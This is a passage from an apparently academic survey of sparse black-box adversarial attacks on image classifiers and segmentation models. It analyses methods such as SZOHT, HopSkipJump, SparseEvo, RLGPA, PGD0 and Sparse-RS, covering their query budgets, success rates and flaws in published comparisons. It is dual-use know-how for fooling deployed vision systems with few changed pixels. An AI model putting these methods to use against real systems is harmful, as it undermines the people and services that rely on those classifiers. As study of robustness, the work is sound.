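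Huang and colleagues speed up such methods for losses that average over many examples, such as a search for one perturbation that fools many images. Each step estimates the gradient on a few randomly chosen images. To correct for the random choice, a technique called variance reduction subtracts the same images' gradient at an earlier point and adds the average gradient over all images at that point. With coordinate-wise estimates, this improves the error bound after $T$ steps from order $\sqrt{d/T}$ to $d/T$. Reducing the bound to 0.01 then takes about a hundredth as many steps, though each step needs two queries per colour value per image.

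An attacker with a single image gains nothing from this, because the two correction terms cancel. The proofs also require a convex penalty, so they don't cover the count of changed pixels.

### Hard thresholding with estimated gradients

The penalty methods leave the attacker to find the weight that gives the desired sparsity. Hard thresholding fixes the number of changes directly. After each step against the gradient, it keeps the $k$ largest entries and sets the rest to zero:

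$$\delta \leftarrow H_k(\delta - \eta\hat g).$$

de Vazelhes, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Zeroth-Order Hard-Thresholding*, combined this with random-direction estimates in an algorithm called SZOHT and asked when it converges.

Thresholding can move the search away from the solution. Suppose $k=1$, the solution is (1, 0), and the gradient step has reached (0.5, 0.51), which is 0.71 away. Thresholding keeps the second entry because it is slightly larger, giving (0, 0.51), which is 1.12 away. Applying shrinkage to two points never increases the distance between them.

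If the solution has $k^*$ nonzero entries, thresholding multiplies the distance to it by at most

$$A = \sqrt{1 + \tfrac12\Big(r + \sqrt{(4+r)\,r}\Big)}, \qquad r = k^*/k.$$

This is 1.62 if the attacker keeps exactly $k^*$ entries and 1.05 if they keep a hundred times as many. The gradient step has to make up for the expansion. In the theorem it multiplies the distance by a factor $B$ below 1, with

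$$B^2 = 1 - \frac{1}{(4\varepsilon+1)\,\kappa^2}, \qquad \varepsilon \approx 2 + \frac{2(2k+k^*+2)}{q},$$

when each of the $q$ random directions changes every value. The condition number $\kappa$ is the ratio of the loss's largest to its smallest curvature along sparse directions. The search converges, up to a remaining error, if $AB<1$.

Raising $k$ reduces the expansion but increases $\varepsilon$, because the estimate must be accurate on more entries. This is the conflict between gradient error and expansivity in the paper's subtitle. The attacker can resolve it only by using more directions. SZOHT's guarantee requires a minimum number of directions per step, whereas ordinary zeroth-order descent can work with one if the steps are small enough.

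For smooth losses, de Vazelhes and colleagues show that it is enough to have

$$k \ge (86\kappa^4 - 12\kappa^2)\,k^* \quad\text{and}\quad q \ge 2(2k+k^*+2).$$

In the best case, $\kappa=1$, the attacker has to keep 74 entries and use 302 directions per step to be sure of approaching a solution with one nonzero entry. With $\kappa=2$, the figures are 1,328 and 5,318. The paper also states a minimum for $q$, but its constants don't agree with the condition above, so the exact minimum is uncertain. For $\kappa=1$ and $k^*=5$, the stated minimum is about 2,700, but the condition guarantees convergence with 1,494.

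A test on a simple quadratic function with 5,000 variables confirms that the number of directions, $q$, matters. With $k^*=5$ and $k=370$, the search moved away from the solution when it used 1 or 20 directions. In another test, with $k=500$ and 2,014 directions, progress was the same whatever the number of variables, as the condition implies. The guarantee doesn't cover the attacks below, because a classifier's margin may not curve upwards in the directions that matter, as both test functions do.

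### The few-pixel attacks

De Vazelhes and colleagues compared SZOHT with three methods that use L1. RSPGF is a proximal method, ZORO is the compressed-sensing method that ZORO-FA is named after, and ZSCG keeps the perturbation within a fixed L1 distance. The last column of the table is the reported number of iterations multiplied by $q+1$, the number of queries per iteration.

| Dataset | Values kept (k) | Share of all values | Success, SZOHT | Success, L1 methods | Queries, SZOHT |
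|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 20 | 2.5% | 79% | 75–79% | about 400 |
| CIFAR-10 | 60 | 1.9% | 91% | 83–86% | about 26,000 |
| ImageNet | 100,000 | 37.3% | 95% | 76–91% | about 6,200 |

All three L1 methods changed 100% of the values on every dataset. The comparison favours the exact count, because De Vazelhes and colleagues tuned the methods to reach a similar loss and nothing pushed the L1 methods towards a small count. The 100% is also odd for ZSCG, because it moves towards one corner of the L1 limit at a time and each corner changes a single value. It took 126 iterations on CIFAR-10, so it must have made many smaller moves within each iteration to change all 3,072 values.

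The ImageNet attack changes 100,000 values, which at three values per pixel cover at least 33,000 of the 89,401 pixels, so it is sparse only compared with changing every pixel. The MNIST result has the same problem as ZO-ADMM's, since 20 changes should give an L2 distance of at most 4.5, but the reported distance is 8.5. Either that figure is a squared distance or the attack let colours leave their valid range, since its formulation does not limit them.

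### Adding colour limits

*Optimization over Sparse Support-Preserving Sets* analyses hard thresholding with such limits. Keeping the $k$ largest entries and then clipping them may not give the closest allowed perturbation, although clipping only moves values towards zero and so never adds a change. Suppose the gradient step proposes (0.9, 0.6), the first value can change by only 0.1, the second can change by the full 0.6, and $k=1$. Thresholding keeps the first value and clips it to 0.1, which leaves a squared distance of 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. Keeping the second would leave 0.81. The exact solution keeps the $k$ entries with the largest $a^2-(a-\text{clip}(a))^2$ and clips them, which takes no extra queries.

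The paper proves that thresholding and clipping still comes close to the best possible loss if $k$ is large enough. For restricted strongly convex losses, halving the allowed excess loss requires four times as many entries. The paper's zeroth-order version also removes SZOHT's leftover error, except for the part caused by the finite step used to estimate the gradient. It lowers the required $k$ from order $\kappa^4k^*$ to order $\kappa^2k^*$.

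### Variance-reduced versions

*New Insight of Variance reduce in Zero-Order Hard-Thresholding* modifies SZOHT with the correction that Huang and colleagues use. The modified method's convergence condition no longer sets a minimum for $q$, although $q$ still affects the speed of convergence. The paper concludes that variance reduction can "mitigate the conflict, but cannot resolve it".

Its attack looks for one perturbation of 60 colour values that makes the classifier mislabel ten CIFAR-10 photographs of aeroplanes. It uses 10 random directions per gradient estimate and at most 600 evaluations of the loss. SARAH-SZHT, the best of the new methods, succeeded on seven of the ten photographs by the paper's count, but the predicted classes printed in the paper show only six. By those classes, plain SZOHT succeeded on five and the other two variance-reduced methods on four each. Three of the photographs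 were misclassified under all five methods. Ten images are too few to rank the methods on these results.

### Small changes that never accumulate

Even with exact gradients, hard thresholding can prevent an attack from changing a useful colour value. Thresholding keeps a change to a previously unchanged value only if a single step makes that change larger than the smallest one already kept. Otherwise it resets the change to zero, and the next step starts again from there.

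Suppose the attack may change only one colour value of a CIFAR-10 image. It has raised value A by 0.3, and raising it further no longer helps. The loss has a slope of 2 with respect to value B, so with a step size of 0.1 each step would change B by 0.2. Thresholding discards this change every time because it is smaller than 0.3. If the changes could add up, B's total would exceed A's after two steps.

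Noise can push B over the threshold, but it can also push values with no effect over it. If the error in each slope has a standard deviation of 1, each proposal is off by about 0.1. The largest of the about 3,070 proposals for values with no effect is then typically around 0.37. B has the largest proposal in only about 4% of steps, while a value with no effect has it in roughly 70%.

A larger step size would include B immediately, but it would increase the noise by the same factor. Averaging over more directions would reduce the noise, but B would still be excluded for the original reason. The first step is especially important because every value starts at zero, so the attack keeps the $k$ largest entries of its first estimate. With the settings above, the cosine between that estimate and the true gradient is about 0.5 for SZOHT on CIFAR-10, 0.11 on MNIST, and 0.06 in the test with ten aeroplanes.

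ZO-ADMM loses less information, because $\delta$ and the multiplier keep their values when the L0 step sets $z$ to zero. But the entry for a weak pixel settles at its slope divided by $\rho$, and if that is below the cut-off, more iterations don't help. An attacker using hard thresholding could instead keep a running total of all the gradient estimates and threshold only the image sent to the classifier. B's proposals would then add up while the errors partly cancelled, as in the version of JSMA that Croce and colleagues built.

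## When only the label is visible

An attacker who sees only the predicted class learns nothing from small changes to an ordinary photograph, because the label stays the same until the image crosses a decision boundary. Near the boundary, averaging the label over random noise gives a usable gradient, but doesn't reduce the number of changed pixels. Hard-label attacks therefore start from an image that the classifier already gets wrong and bring it closer to the original. Some do this by estimating the direction of the boundary, and others by restoring original pixels and checking the label.

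### Estimating the direction of the boundary

The best-known estimate comes from Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019), in *HopSkipJumpAttack*. Their attack, HopSkipJump, takes an image $x_t$ that lies almost exactly on the boundary and adds short random steps to it:

$$\hat n = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B}\phi(x_t + h u_b)\,u_b .$$

The directions $u_b$ have length 1, $h$ is the step length, and $\phi$ is 1 if the classifier mislabels the image after the step and −1 if it labels it correctly. The average keeps the steps that cross into the wrong class and reverses the others, so every term points at least partly towards the wrong class. The sideways parts cancel out, and the average approaches the boundary normal, which is perpendicular to the boundary and is also the direction in which the margin falls fastest.

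In the earlier example with the gradient (−0.8, 0.1, 0.2), a step along the pattern (0.5, −1.2, 0.9) changed the margin at a rate of −0.34. An attacker who sees the scores would multiply the pattern by 0.34. An attacker who sees only the label learns just that the margin fell, and adds the pattern at full size.

The step has to be short because the boundary curves. But if the step is too short to reach the boundary from $x_t$, every label is the same and the estimate is useless. HopSkipJump sets $h$ to the current L2 distance from the original divided by $d$, and finds the boundary by a binary search that takes about 26 queries for an ImageNet image. It also subtracts the average label from each label, which reduces the noise when most steps land on the same side of the boundary.

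One round of the attack is

$$x_{t+1} = \alpha_t x + (1-\alpha_t)\left(x_t + \xi_t \frac{\hat n}{\|\hat n\|_2}\right).$$

The attack first moves along the normal into the wrong class, halving the step $\xi_t$ until the resulting image is misclassified. It then moves straight towards the original image $x$ until it meets the boundary again, which determines $\alpha_t$. The new boundary point is usually closer to $x$. The number of random directions starts at 100 and grows with the square root of the round number.

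In untargeted attacks on an ImageNet network, the median L2 distance was 9.75 after 1,000 queries, 2.30 after 5,000 and 0.84 after 20,000. The older Boundary Attack of Brendel and colleagues, which accepts or rejects random steps, reached 36.9, 32.0 and 2.7 at the same query counts.

This procedure does not reduce the number of changed pixels. The attack starts by blending the photograph with random noise, which changes almost every colour value, and moving towards the original shrinks all the changes by the same factor. An L2 distance of 0.84 spread evenly over 150,528 colour values changes each one by about half a grey level.

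### How much a label reveals

For a flat boundary, the cosine between the estimate and the true normal is about

$$\cos(\hat n, n) \approx \sqrt{\frac{B}{B+\pi d/2}} .$$

With scores the formula was $\sqrt{q/(q+d)}$, so seeing only the sign of each change requires about 1.57 times as many patterns to reach the same cosine. But NES uses two queries per pattern and HopSkipJump only one. With 10,000 queries on an ImageNet picture, the cosine is 0.20 for labels and 0.18 for NES. Comparing each noisy score with that of the unaltered image, at one query per pattern, would give 0.25. Labels are therefore nearly as informative as scores for estimating a direction once the attacker is at the boundary. The extra queries are needed to find the boundary and return to it in every round.

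The estimate is hardly better than NES's for choosing pixels, because the noise in each entry is about 1.25% of the normal vector's length. That is nearly five times the size of a typical entry when the normal is spread evenly across its entries.

### Distance along a ray

OPT and Sign-OPT, two attacks by Cheng and colleagues, turn the label into a continuous quantity in another way. For each direction $\theta$, they consider how far the attacker has to travel from the original image before the label changes:

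$$g(\theta) = \min\left\{\lambda > 0 : \text{class}\left(x + \lambda\frac{\theta}{\|\theta\|_2}\right) \neq y\right\}.$$

The distance to the boundary, $g$, usually varies smoothly with direction, so the attacker can estimate its gradient with a zeroth-order formula and search for the direction with the nearest boundary. OPT needs a binary search for every value of $g$. Sign-OPT uses fewer queries because it checks only whether the boundary is nearer in a slightly different direction. It queries the label once, at the old distance along the new direction. If the classifier is wrong at that point, the new direction has a nearer boundary.

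The ray distance is an L2 length, so minimising it spreads the change over many values, as in any L2 attack. In the five-value example, the attack would turn from the best two-value direction towards one that changes all five.

Moving along a ray cannot remove a pixel either. Multiplying a perturbation by a positive number leaves its zeros at zero and its nonzero entries nonzero, so

$$\|\lambda\theta\|_0 = \|\theta\|_0 \quad \text{for every } \lambda > 0 .$$

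Suppose the attacker minimised the number of changed colour values at the boundary instead of the distance to it. For every direction that reaches the boundary within the colour limits, this number is $\|\theta\|_0$, whatever the value of $g(\theta)$, so the classifier determines only which directions succeed. Estimating a gradient of this number fails because a random change to $\theta$ makes the attack alter every colour value.

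An attacker can still choose a sparse ray in advance. *LSDAT* (Esmaeili, Edraki and colleagues, 2021) splits both the photograph and an image from another class into a simple background and a sparse part that holds edges and other details, using the L1 norm in place of a count of nonzero pixels. The attack then gradually replaces the photograph's sparse part with that of the other image, using one query per step, and stops when the label changes. If the label never changes, the attack tries a different image. This can take very few queries, because the attack never estimates the boundary. But the choice of pixels depends only on the two images, and the attacker uses the classifier's answers only to decide when to stop or start again.

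### From a boundary normal to a few pixels

GeoDA, by Rahmati and colleagues (2020), estimates the boundary normal from labels, much as HopSkipJump does. Esmaeili and colleagues describe it as an adaptation of DeepFool to the label-only setting. Its sparse version uses the estimated normal in an L1 step like SparseFool's, which moves colour values to their limits in order of their entries in the normal.

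The L1 step needs few queries, so the result depends mainly on how accurately the attacker estimates the normal. Suppose an ImageNet picture is 0.84 from a flat boundary, each colour value can change by up to 0.5, and the entries of the normal follow a bell curve. With the exact normal, the attacker must change about 190 colour values. With a normal estimated from 10,000 labels, the number rises to about 1,080, because the selected values have only a fifth of the effect of the best ones.

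Another option is to discard a dense attack's smallest changes after each round. Vo, Abbasnejad and Ranasinghe (2022), in *Query Efficient Decision Based Sparse Attacks Against Black-Box Deep Learning Models*, tried this with HopSkipJump. Their modified attack sorted the pixels by the size of the change, used a binary search to find how few changes it could keep, and restored the other pixels. After 20,000 queries in targeted attacks on CIFAR-10, it still changed 94% of the pixels on average, while SparseEvo, the new attack they propose, changed 2.5%.

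They partly blame the number of queries the binary search needs, but searching among 1,024 pixels takes only about ten. Their other explanation, that the next HopSkipJump step changes the whole image again and undoes the previous round's work, is more convincing. Puzzlingly, they also describe the attack as keeping the pixels that differ least from the original. If the code did that, it restored the largest changes first, and the experiment is weak evidence about thresholding an estimated normal.

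### Testing pixels one at a time

An attacker who only wants to know which pixels matter can find out from labels, without estimating the whole normal. Suppose the image is a short distance from the boundary, on the correct side, and the attacker changes one colour value by a large fixed amount. The label flips only if the change has an effect larger than the remaining margin. Testing both directions takes two queries, so 10,000 queries can test 5,000 values. If the distance lets about 50 of them flip the label, they are the same 50 that an attacker with scores would have picked from those 5,000.

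Restoration attacks apply this test to an image that is already misclassified. They restore part of the image to the original and keep the restoration if the label is still wrong, so the number of changed pixels never rises. A targeted attack starts from a photograph of the target class. An untargeted attack can start from the original image with random pixels set to black or white until the label changes, which leaves most pixels untouched.

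With each query, Pointwise, by Schott and colleagues, tries to restore one randomly chosen colour value to its original level. Vo and colleagues report that it hardly reduces the number of changed pixels in targeted attacks. A pixel counts as restored only when all three of its colour values are restored, so if a share $r$ of the colour values has been tested and every test succeeded, only a share $r^3$ of the pixels is restored. This calculation reproduces the figures Vo and colleagues report.

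| Targeted attack by Pointwise | Pixels still changed if every test succeeds | Reported median |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 1,000 queries | 96.6% | 96.1% |
| CIFAR-10, 2,000 queries | 72.4% | 78.6% |
| ImageNet, 10,000 queries | 99.97% | 99.97% |
| ImageNet, 20,000 queries | 99.77% | 99.75% |

On ImageNet, then, Pointwise fell short because it ran out of queries long before it had tried every colour value, not because it chose badly. By the end, it could have restored at most 13% of the image's colour values.

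Zhou and colleagues report that Pointwise left 74.6% of colour values changed after 10,000 queries on ImageNet. Restoring one value per query could not have brought the figure below 93%, so their version must restore several at once or start from an image closer to the original.

### How many pixels to restore at once

Restoring a group of values with one query is faster, but the whole group fails if it contains a value that the attack needs. If a share $f$ of the changed values is needed, a random group of $g$ values succeeds with probability $(1-f)^g$ and restores

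$$g(1-f)^g$$

values per query on average. This is largest when $g$ is about $1/f$, at which point roughly 37% of the tests succeed. Suppose an ImageNet attack needs 500 colour values. While all 150,528 are still changed, the best group size is about 300. When 5,000 remain, it is about 10.

An experiment by Vo and colleagues shows this shift. They modified Pointwise to restore 4, 8, 16, 32, 64 or 128 values per query and ran each version on 100 pairs of ImageNet pictures. The table gives the best version at each budget and the average share of pixels still changed.

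| Queries | Best group size | Pixels changed, grouped Pointwise | Pixels changed, SparseEvo |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 128 | 77% | 46% |
| 4,000 | 64 | 67% | 26% |
| 8,000 | 32 | 54% | 8% |
| 12,000 | 16 | 45% | 3% |
| 20,000 | 8 | 35% | 1% |

A version with large groups progresses quickly and then stalls, while one with small groups starts slowly. SparseEvo does better than versions with any fixed group size, partly because it restores whole pixels and partly because its groups shrink during the attack.

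### SparseEvo

SparseEvo represents each candidate by a mask with one bit per pixel. A 1 takes the pixel from the starting image, and a 0 takes it from the original. Colours never change, so the attack searches only over supports. It keeps ten masks, each of which initially restores a different random 0.4% of the pixels. In every round it creates a new mask in three steps:

1. It mixes two randomly chosen masks, taking each bit from one or the other.
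2. It takes the best mask so far and restores every pixel that the mixture restores.
3. It restores a further random share of the remaining pixels, 0.1% in targeted ImageNet attacks and 1% on CIFAR-10.

One query then checks the label. If the image is still misclassified and the new mask ranks above the worst of the ten, the new mask replaces the worst one.

The ranking uses the L2 distance from the original, with an infinite distance for any mask that fails. Vo and colleagues explain that minimising the count is NP-hard, that SparseFool replaced it with L1, and that they found L2 to work better than L1, though they show no comparison. NP-hardness doesn't explain the choice, because counting the 1s in a given mask is trivial and switching to L2 leaves the search for the best mask as hard as before.

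By the published rules, the choice of distance hardly matters. A new mask changes only pixels that the best mask also changes, and gives them the same colours. Restoring some of those pixels to their original colours lowers the number of changed pixels, L1 and L2, so every new mask that still fools the classifier becomes the best under any of the three measures. The distance affects only which of the ten initial masks goes first and the order in which the others drop out. L2 therefore doesn't steer SparseEvo towards small changes the way it steers HopSkipJump.

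By the same reasoning, all of SparseEvo's initial masks are gone after about ten successes, and each remaining mask keeps every pixel that the best one keeps. Mixing two of them can no longer restore anything new, so only the third step makes progress. SparseEvo then amounts to restoring random groups whose size is a fixed share of the changed pixels. Its tuning tests fit this, since the number of masks made little difference and the share restored at random mattered more.

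In untargeted ImageNet attacks with 5,000 queries, SparseEvo changed a median of about 40 pixels, compared with 60 for Pointwise. In targeted attacks, its median was about 2,560 pixels after 10,000 queries and 380 after 20,000. On CIFAR-10, SparseEvo changed 26 pixels after 2,000 queries, whereas PGD0 changed 72 despite having exact gradients. This gap reflects the weakness of PGD0 more than the value of label-only feedback. In a later comparison by Zhou and colleagues, again with targeted attacks on CIFAR-10, σ-zero changed a median of 11 colour values, PGD0 48 and SparseEvo 56.

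### RLGPA

The restoration attack of Zhou and colleagues, RLGPA, adapts both the size of the groups and the order in which it tests them. At the standard setting, a group contains 0.2% of the colour values that are still changed. That is about 300 values at the start of an ImageNet attack and 7 on CIFAR-10, and once fewer than 500 remain, the attack tests them one at a time. It has three ways of ordering the tests:

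- **Smallest changes first.** It sorts the colour values by the size of their change and cuts the list into groups.
- **Largest changes first.** It forms random groups and begins with the one whose average change is largest.
- **Memory.** It begins with groups whose values have the best record in earlier tests. A successfully restored value never returns, so for the values that remain this means the fewest failed tests.

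After at most 32 tests, the attack forms new groups. A small neural network, trained by reinforcement learning, chooses the next ordering and whether to halve or double the group size. The network keeps learning from one image to the next.

In targeted attacks on CIFAR-10 with 2,000 queries, RLGPA succeeded on 61% of images while changing at most 1% of the colour values, or 30. Within the same limit, SparseEvo succeeded on 25% and Pointwise on none. On an ImageNet network, with 20,000 queries and a limit of 0.5%, RLGPA succeeded on 75.5% of images and SparseEvo on 29%. After only 1,000 queries on CIFAR-10, however, SparseEvo did better than RLGPA, with a median of 65 changed colour values against 267.

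Counting colour values rather than pixels favours RLGPA. SparseEvo restores whole pixels, so a limit of 30 colour values allows it to change about 10 pixels, while RLGPA can spread the same 30 values over as many as 30 pixels. After 2,000 queries, the median was 26 colour values for RLGPA and 56, or about 19 pixels, for SparseEvo. RLGPA's 26 values could be spread over 9 to 26 pixels, so the comparison does not show which attack changes fewer pixels.

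On 20 test images, the median number of changed colour values fell from 165 with an untrained network to 23 after training on 40 other images. But a fixed rule that always used the memory ordering did about as well as the learned choice, with a median of 25.5 against 24.5. Learning to choose the group size brought no significant gain either, which is unsurprising on CIFAR-10, where the groups shrink to single values long before the attack ends.

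### Does the size of a change show whether it can be undone?

Hard thresholding drops the smallest changes, which is reasonable for a perturbation that minimises L2, where the size of each change follows the gradient. In a restoration attack, the changes come from another photograph, so a large change may have less effect on the classifier's output than a small one. Many changes will also happen to push towards the correct class, so undoing them helps the attacker whatever their size.

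RLGPA's ablations are relevant here because two of its orderings use only the size of the change. The table shows how many colour values remained changed in targeted CIFAR-10 attacks when only some of the orderings were available.

| Orderings available | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest changes first | 173 | 235 |
| Largest changes first | 301 | 344 |
| Both of these | 30 | 79 |
| Memory | 28 | 38 |
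| All three | 24.5 | 36 |

Sorting by size leaves about six times as many changes as remembering which tests failed, but the third row suggests that this is because the attack repeats failed tests, not because size is a poor guide. Suppose 170 values remain and the attack tests the 32 smallest changes one by one. If every test fails, the image stays the same, so an attack that uses only this ordering will repeat those 32 tests until its queries run out. The same happens if it always starts with the largest changes. Switching between the two orderings lets the attack test different values, which would explain why the combination works fairly well although each ordering works badly alone.

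The deadlock is evidence against relying on size. It can occur only when the attack needs all of the smallest changes, at least while the rest of the image stays as it is, and the other variants show that many of the larger changes could be undone. Zhou and colleagues also report that, late in an attack, the memory ordering restored 0.46 values per query, largest first restored 0.10 and smallest first restored 0.04. If size were a good guide at that stage, smallest first should have beaten largest first. However, repeated tests may have lowered the figures for both size orderings, and conditions were not identical because the network chose when to use each ordering.

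Earlier in the attack, restoring large groups of small changes was the most productive option. Ordering by size may therefore help while most changes are unnecessary and stop helping once few are. A cleaner test, which the published ablations don't include, would compare smallest-first order with random order, with both skipping any value that had already failed.

### When one query returns many labels

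Semantic segmentation models assign a class to every pixel of an image, so even a label-only attacker receives thousands of labels per query. The number of pixels whose label has changed works much like a score. *SegPAR* (Song, Go and colleagues, 2026) uses this count to adapt the score-based attack RFPAR to labels alone. Its agent works separately on the region of each predicted class, which stops it from using all its queries on one large, easily attacked area.

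The agent's reward is the number of newly mislabelled pixels minus the number that have returned to their original label. A simpler reward, adapted directly from RFPAR, counted every changed label, so it also rewarded the agent when mislabelled pixels returned to their original label.

Song and colleagues compared the attacks on street scenes with a limit of 1,000 queries. They measured the overlap between the predicted and correct regions, averaged over the classes. For one convolutional model, SegPAR reduced this overlap from 0.80 to 0.10 by changing 3.3% of the pixels, while SparseEvo reduced it to 0.23 by changing 5.4% and Pointwise to 0.43 by changing 5.7%. The overlap stayed much higher for a transformer model, at 0.48 under SegPAR and about 0.60 under the other two attacks.

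## Estimated gradients against random search under a pixel budget

The noise calculations above predict that an attacker with 10,000 queries will choose pixels badly from a random-direction estimate of the gradient. Croce and colleagues tested this on photographs. They ran two gradient attacks, each with the true gradient and with an estimate, and compared them with Sparse-RS, a random search that uses no gradient.

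### The attacks

Sparse-RS starts by picking $k$ pixels at random and randomly setting each of their colour values to 0 or 1, so every changed pixel takes one of eight extreme colours, such as white or pure red. With each query, it restores some of the changed pixels, gives random extreme colours to the same number of new ones, and keeps the result only if the loss falls. With $k = 50$ on ImageNet, it swaps about eight pixels at a time at first, four after 50 queries and one after 4,000. The loss is the margin in untargeted attacks and the cross-entropy (minus the logarithm of the target class's probability) in targeted ones.

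PGD0 is a form of projected gradient descent that keeps only the $k$ most-changed pixels after each step. With true gradients, it ran for 2,000 steps. The black-box version estimates each gradient from a single noise pattern, which takes two queries, so 10,000 queries allow 5,000 steps.

Croce and colleagues adapted the saliency-map attack JSMA to ImageNet as JSMA-CE. JSMA uses a separate gradient for every class score, which takes too much computation with 1,000 classes, so JSMA-CE uses only the gradient of the cross-entropy. It finds the pixel whose three gradient entries have the largest total size, sets each colour channel to 0 or 1 according to the sign of its gradient entry, and repeats until it has changed $k$ pixels. The black-box version, described earlier, instead keeps adding to a single gradient estimate and tries changing the top $k$ pixels together.

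The comparison also includes ZO-ADMM, which handles the loss and the pixel count in separate steps, and CornerSearch, which tests every pixel in all eight extreme colours before trying combinations.

### Untargeted attacks on ImageNet

The test used 500 ImageNet photographs and two networks with no special defence, a VGG and a ResNet. Each attack could change up to 50 of the 50,176 pixels in a photograph. Black-box attacks could make up to 10,000 queries, except CornerSearch, which was allowed 600,000 but was tested on only 100 photographs.

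| Attack | Gradient | Robust error, VGG | Robust error, ResNet | Correctly classified images fooled, VGG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZO-ADMM | estimated | 30.3% | 29.0% | 8% |
| JSMA-CE | true | 42.6% | 39.6% | 24% |
| JSMA-CE | estimated | 49.6% | 44.8% | 34% |
| PGD0 | true | 87.0% | 81.2% | 83% |
| PGD0 | estimated | 61.4% | 51.8% | 49% |
| CornerSearch | none | 82.0% | 72.0% | – |
| Sparse-RS | none | 98.2% | 95.8% | 98% |

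The reported success rates imply that the VGG misclassified about 24% of the unaltered photographs, so most of ZO-ADMM's 30.3% success rate comes from images the network already got wrong. The last column excludes those images, which also makes the loss from estimating gradients clearer. On the remaining images, PGD0 succeeded 83% of the time with true gradients and 49% with estimates.

Sparse-RS failed on nine of the 379 images that the VGG had classified correctly. Its median attack took 88 queries. The success rate varied little with the random seed, averaging 97.4% over ten runs with a standard deviation of 0.4 percentage points.

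### Choosing pixels from one noise pattern

PGD0's estimate contains almost no information about which pixels to change. With a single noise pattern, the estimate is that pattern multiplied by one measured slope, so sorting its entries by size just sorts the pattern's random numbers. The classifier's scores determine only whether the attack adds or subtracts the pattern.

Even that choice is little better than chance for the pixels that the attack keeps. If the gradient is spread evenly, the 50 pixels with the strongest noise account for only 0.6% of the variance in the measured slope. On a linear classifier, the sign would then be right for those 50 pixels as a group about 52% of the time.

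PGD0 with estimated gradients therefore comes close to trying random sets of pixels, and its query counts are consistent with that. When Croce and colleagues raised the budget to 150 pixels, the attack succeeded on 68% of the VGG images. More than half of all the images took at most 42 queries, and the successful attacks averaged about 380. The attack failed on the other 32% even after 10,000 queries, whereas Sparse-RS succeeded on every image at this budget. Evidently, changing almost any 150 pixels to extreme colours is enough to fool an undefended network on many images, and trying more random sets does little against the rest.

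Croce and colleagues also tried more noise patterns per step, but the attack needed more queries and its success rate stayed about the same. By the earlier formula, going from one pattern to 50 raises the cosine between the estimate and the true gradient from 0.003 to 0.018, still far too low for ranking pixels.

Sparse-RS also starts from a random set of pixels, but it keeps the ones that help. In an ablation, Croce and colleagues fixed the share of the set that it swaps with each query. The success rate was significantly worse for the largest shares. The largest was 100%, where the attack draws a new random set with each query and keeps the best one found.

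### Why JSMA-CE did better with a worse gradient

JSMA-CE fooled 127 of the 379 VGG images with estimated gradients and 92 with true gradients. It also did better with estimates on the ResNet, so chance is unlikely to explain the improvement. However, the two versions differ in more than the quality of the gradient.

With true gradients, JSMA-CE builds a single set of pixels and never removes a pixel, even if an early choice was poor. With estimated gradients, it tests a new set of 50 pixels after every 10 queries, or 1,000 sets in all, and needs only one to work. The first estimates use only a few noise patterns, so the first sets are nearly random. Successive sets overlap more and more as the estimate stabilises, so the 1,000 tests amount to far fewer independent attempts.

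PGD0 with estimated gradients draws a new noise pattern at every step, so it tries more varied sets of pixels than JSMA-CE but has even less information about the gradient. It fooled VGG on 49% of the images, compared with 34% for JSMA-CE. This fits the idea that trying many sets of pixels matters more here than ranking the pixels well, although the two attacks also differ in other ways.

JSMA-CE also makes poor use of a true gradient because, like SparseFool, it ranks by slope alone and ignores how much each colour value can change.

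### Targeted attacks

Random sets of pixels are much less likely to succeed when the attacker wants one particular wrong class out of 999. Croce and colleagues tested this targeted setting with a budget of 150 pixels and 100,000 queries. The table gives success rates rather than robust errors.

| Attack | Gradient | VGG | ResNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| JSMA-CE | true | 0.4% | 1.4% |
| JSMA-CE | estimated | 0.0% | 0.0% |
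| PGD0 | true | 62.8% | 67.8% |
| PGD0 | estimated | 0.4% | 1.4% |
| CornerSearch (450,000 queries, 100 images) | none | 3.0% | 2.0% |
| Sparse-RS | none | 98.2% | 95.6% |

JSMA-CE no longer benefits from estimated gradients, as expected if its advantage in the untargeted test came from lucky sets. PGD0 with estimates succeeded on about two of 500 images, although it used 50 patterns per step and carried each estimate over to the next step. Sparse-RS took a median of 4,914 queries on the VGG and 6,960 on the ResNet.

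### Noise and poor use of the gradient

PGD0's fall from 62.8% to 0.4% is the clearest sign that noise harmed the attack, because both versions use the same kind of step and the same projection. Their step sizes and number of steps differed, but Croce and colleagues tuned the black-box version separately, so these differences are unlikely to explain so large a gap.

Even with true gradients, JSMA-CE reached only 0.4% and PGD0 did worse than random search, so these failures come from how the attacks use the gradient, not from noise. PGD0, like other hard-thresholding attacks, discards small changes before they can add up, and JSMA-CE cannot undo a choice.

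Other attacks used true gradients more effectively, so random search's wins can't be explained by gradients being useless for sparse attacks in general. In targeted attacks limited to 150 colour values, PDPGD, a proximal attack whose penalty lies between L1 and the exact count, had success rates of 92.8% on the VGG and 94.2% on the ResNet, compared with 90.8% and 80.0% for Sparse-RS. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* reports that a newer white-box attack, sparse projected gradient descent (sPGD), beats Sparse-RS on three of five ImageNet networks at a budget of 50 pixels. On one of them, a transformer, sPGD left 30.5% of images unbroken and Sparse-RS 40.3%, though sPGD used about three times as much computation.

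### When the attacker does not choose the pixels

In a further experiment, Croce and colleagues let the attacker change only a frame around the edge of the photograph, so the attacker can choose any colours for the pixels but not their positions. The frame was two pixels wide (1,776 pixels) for untargeted attacks and three pixels wide (2,652 pixels) for targeted attacks.

| Attack on the frame | Untargeted, VGG | Untargeted, ResNet | Targeted, VGG | Targeted, ResNet |
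|---|---|---|---|---|
| True gradient | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Estimated gradient | 57.6% | 70.6% | 16.1% | 40.6% |
| Random search | 90.2% | 94.0% | 65.7% | 88.0% |

The black-box attacks had 10,000 queries when untargeted and 50,000 when targeted. Estimating the gradient clearly lowers the success rate even when the attacker doesn't choose the pixels. But the targeted attack on the frame kept 16% to 41% of the success it had with true gradients, whereas PGD0, which also had to choose the pixels, kept about 1% to 2%. This agrees with the earlier calculation that choosing pixels requires a more accurate estimate than colouring them.

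The two tests are not fully comparable, because the frame contains many more pixels than the budget of 150. The noise also covers only the frame's colour values, about 5,300 in the untargeted case instead of 150,528. With five patterns per step, the same formula gives a cosine of about 0.03, more than ten times PGD0's in the untargeted test.

### Keeping only the changes that help

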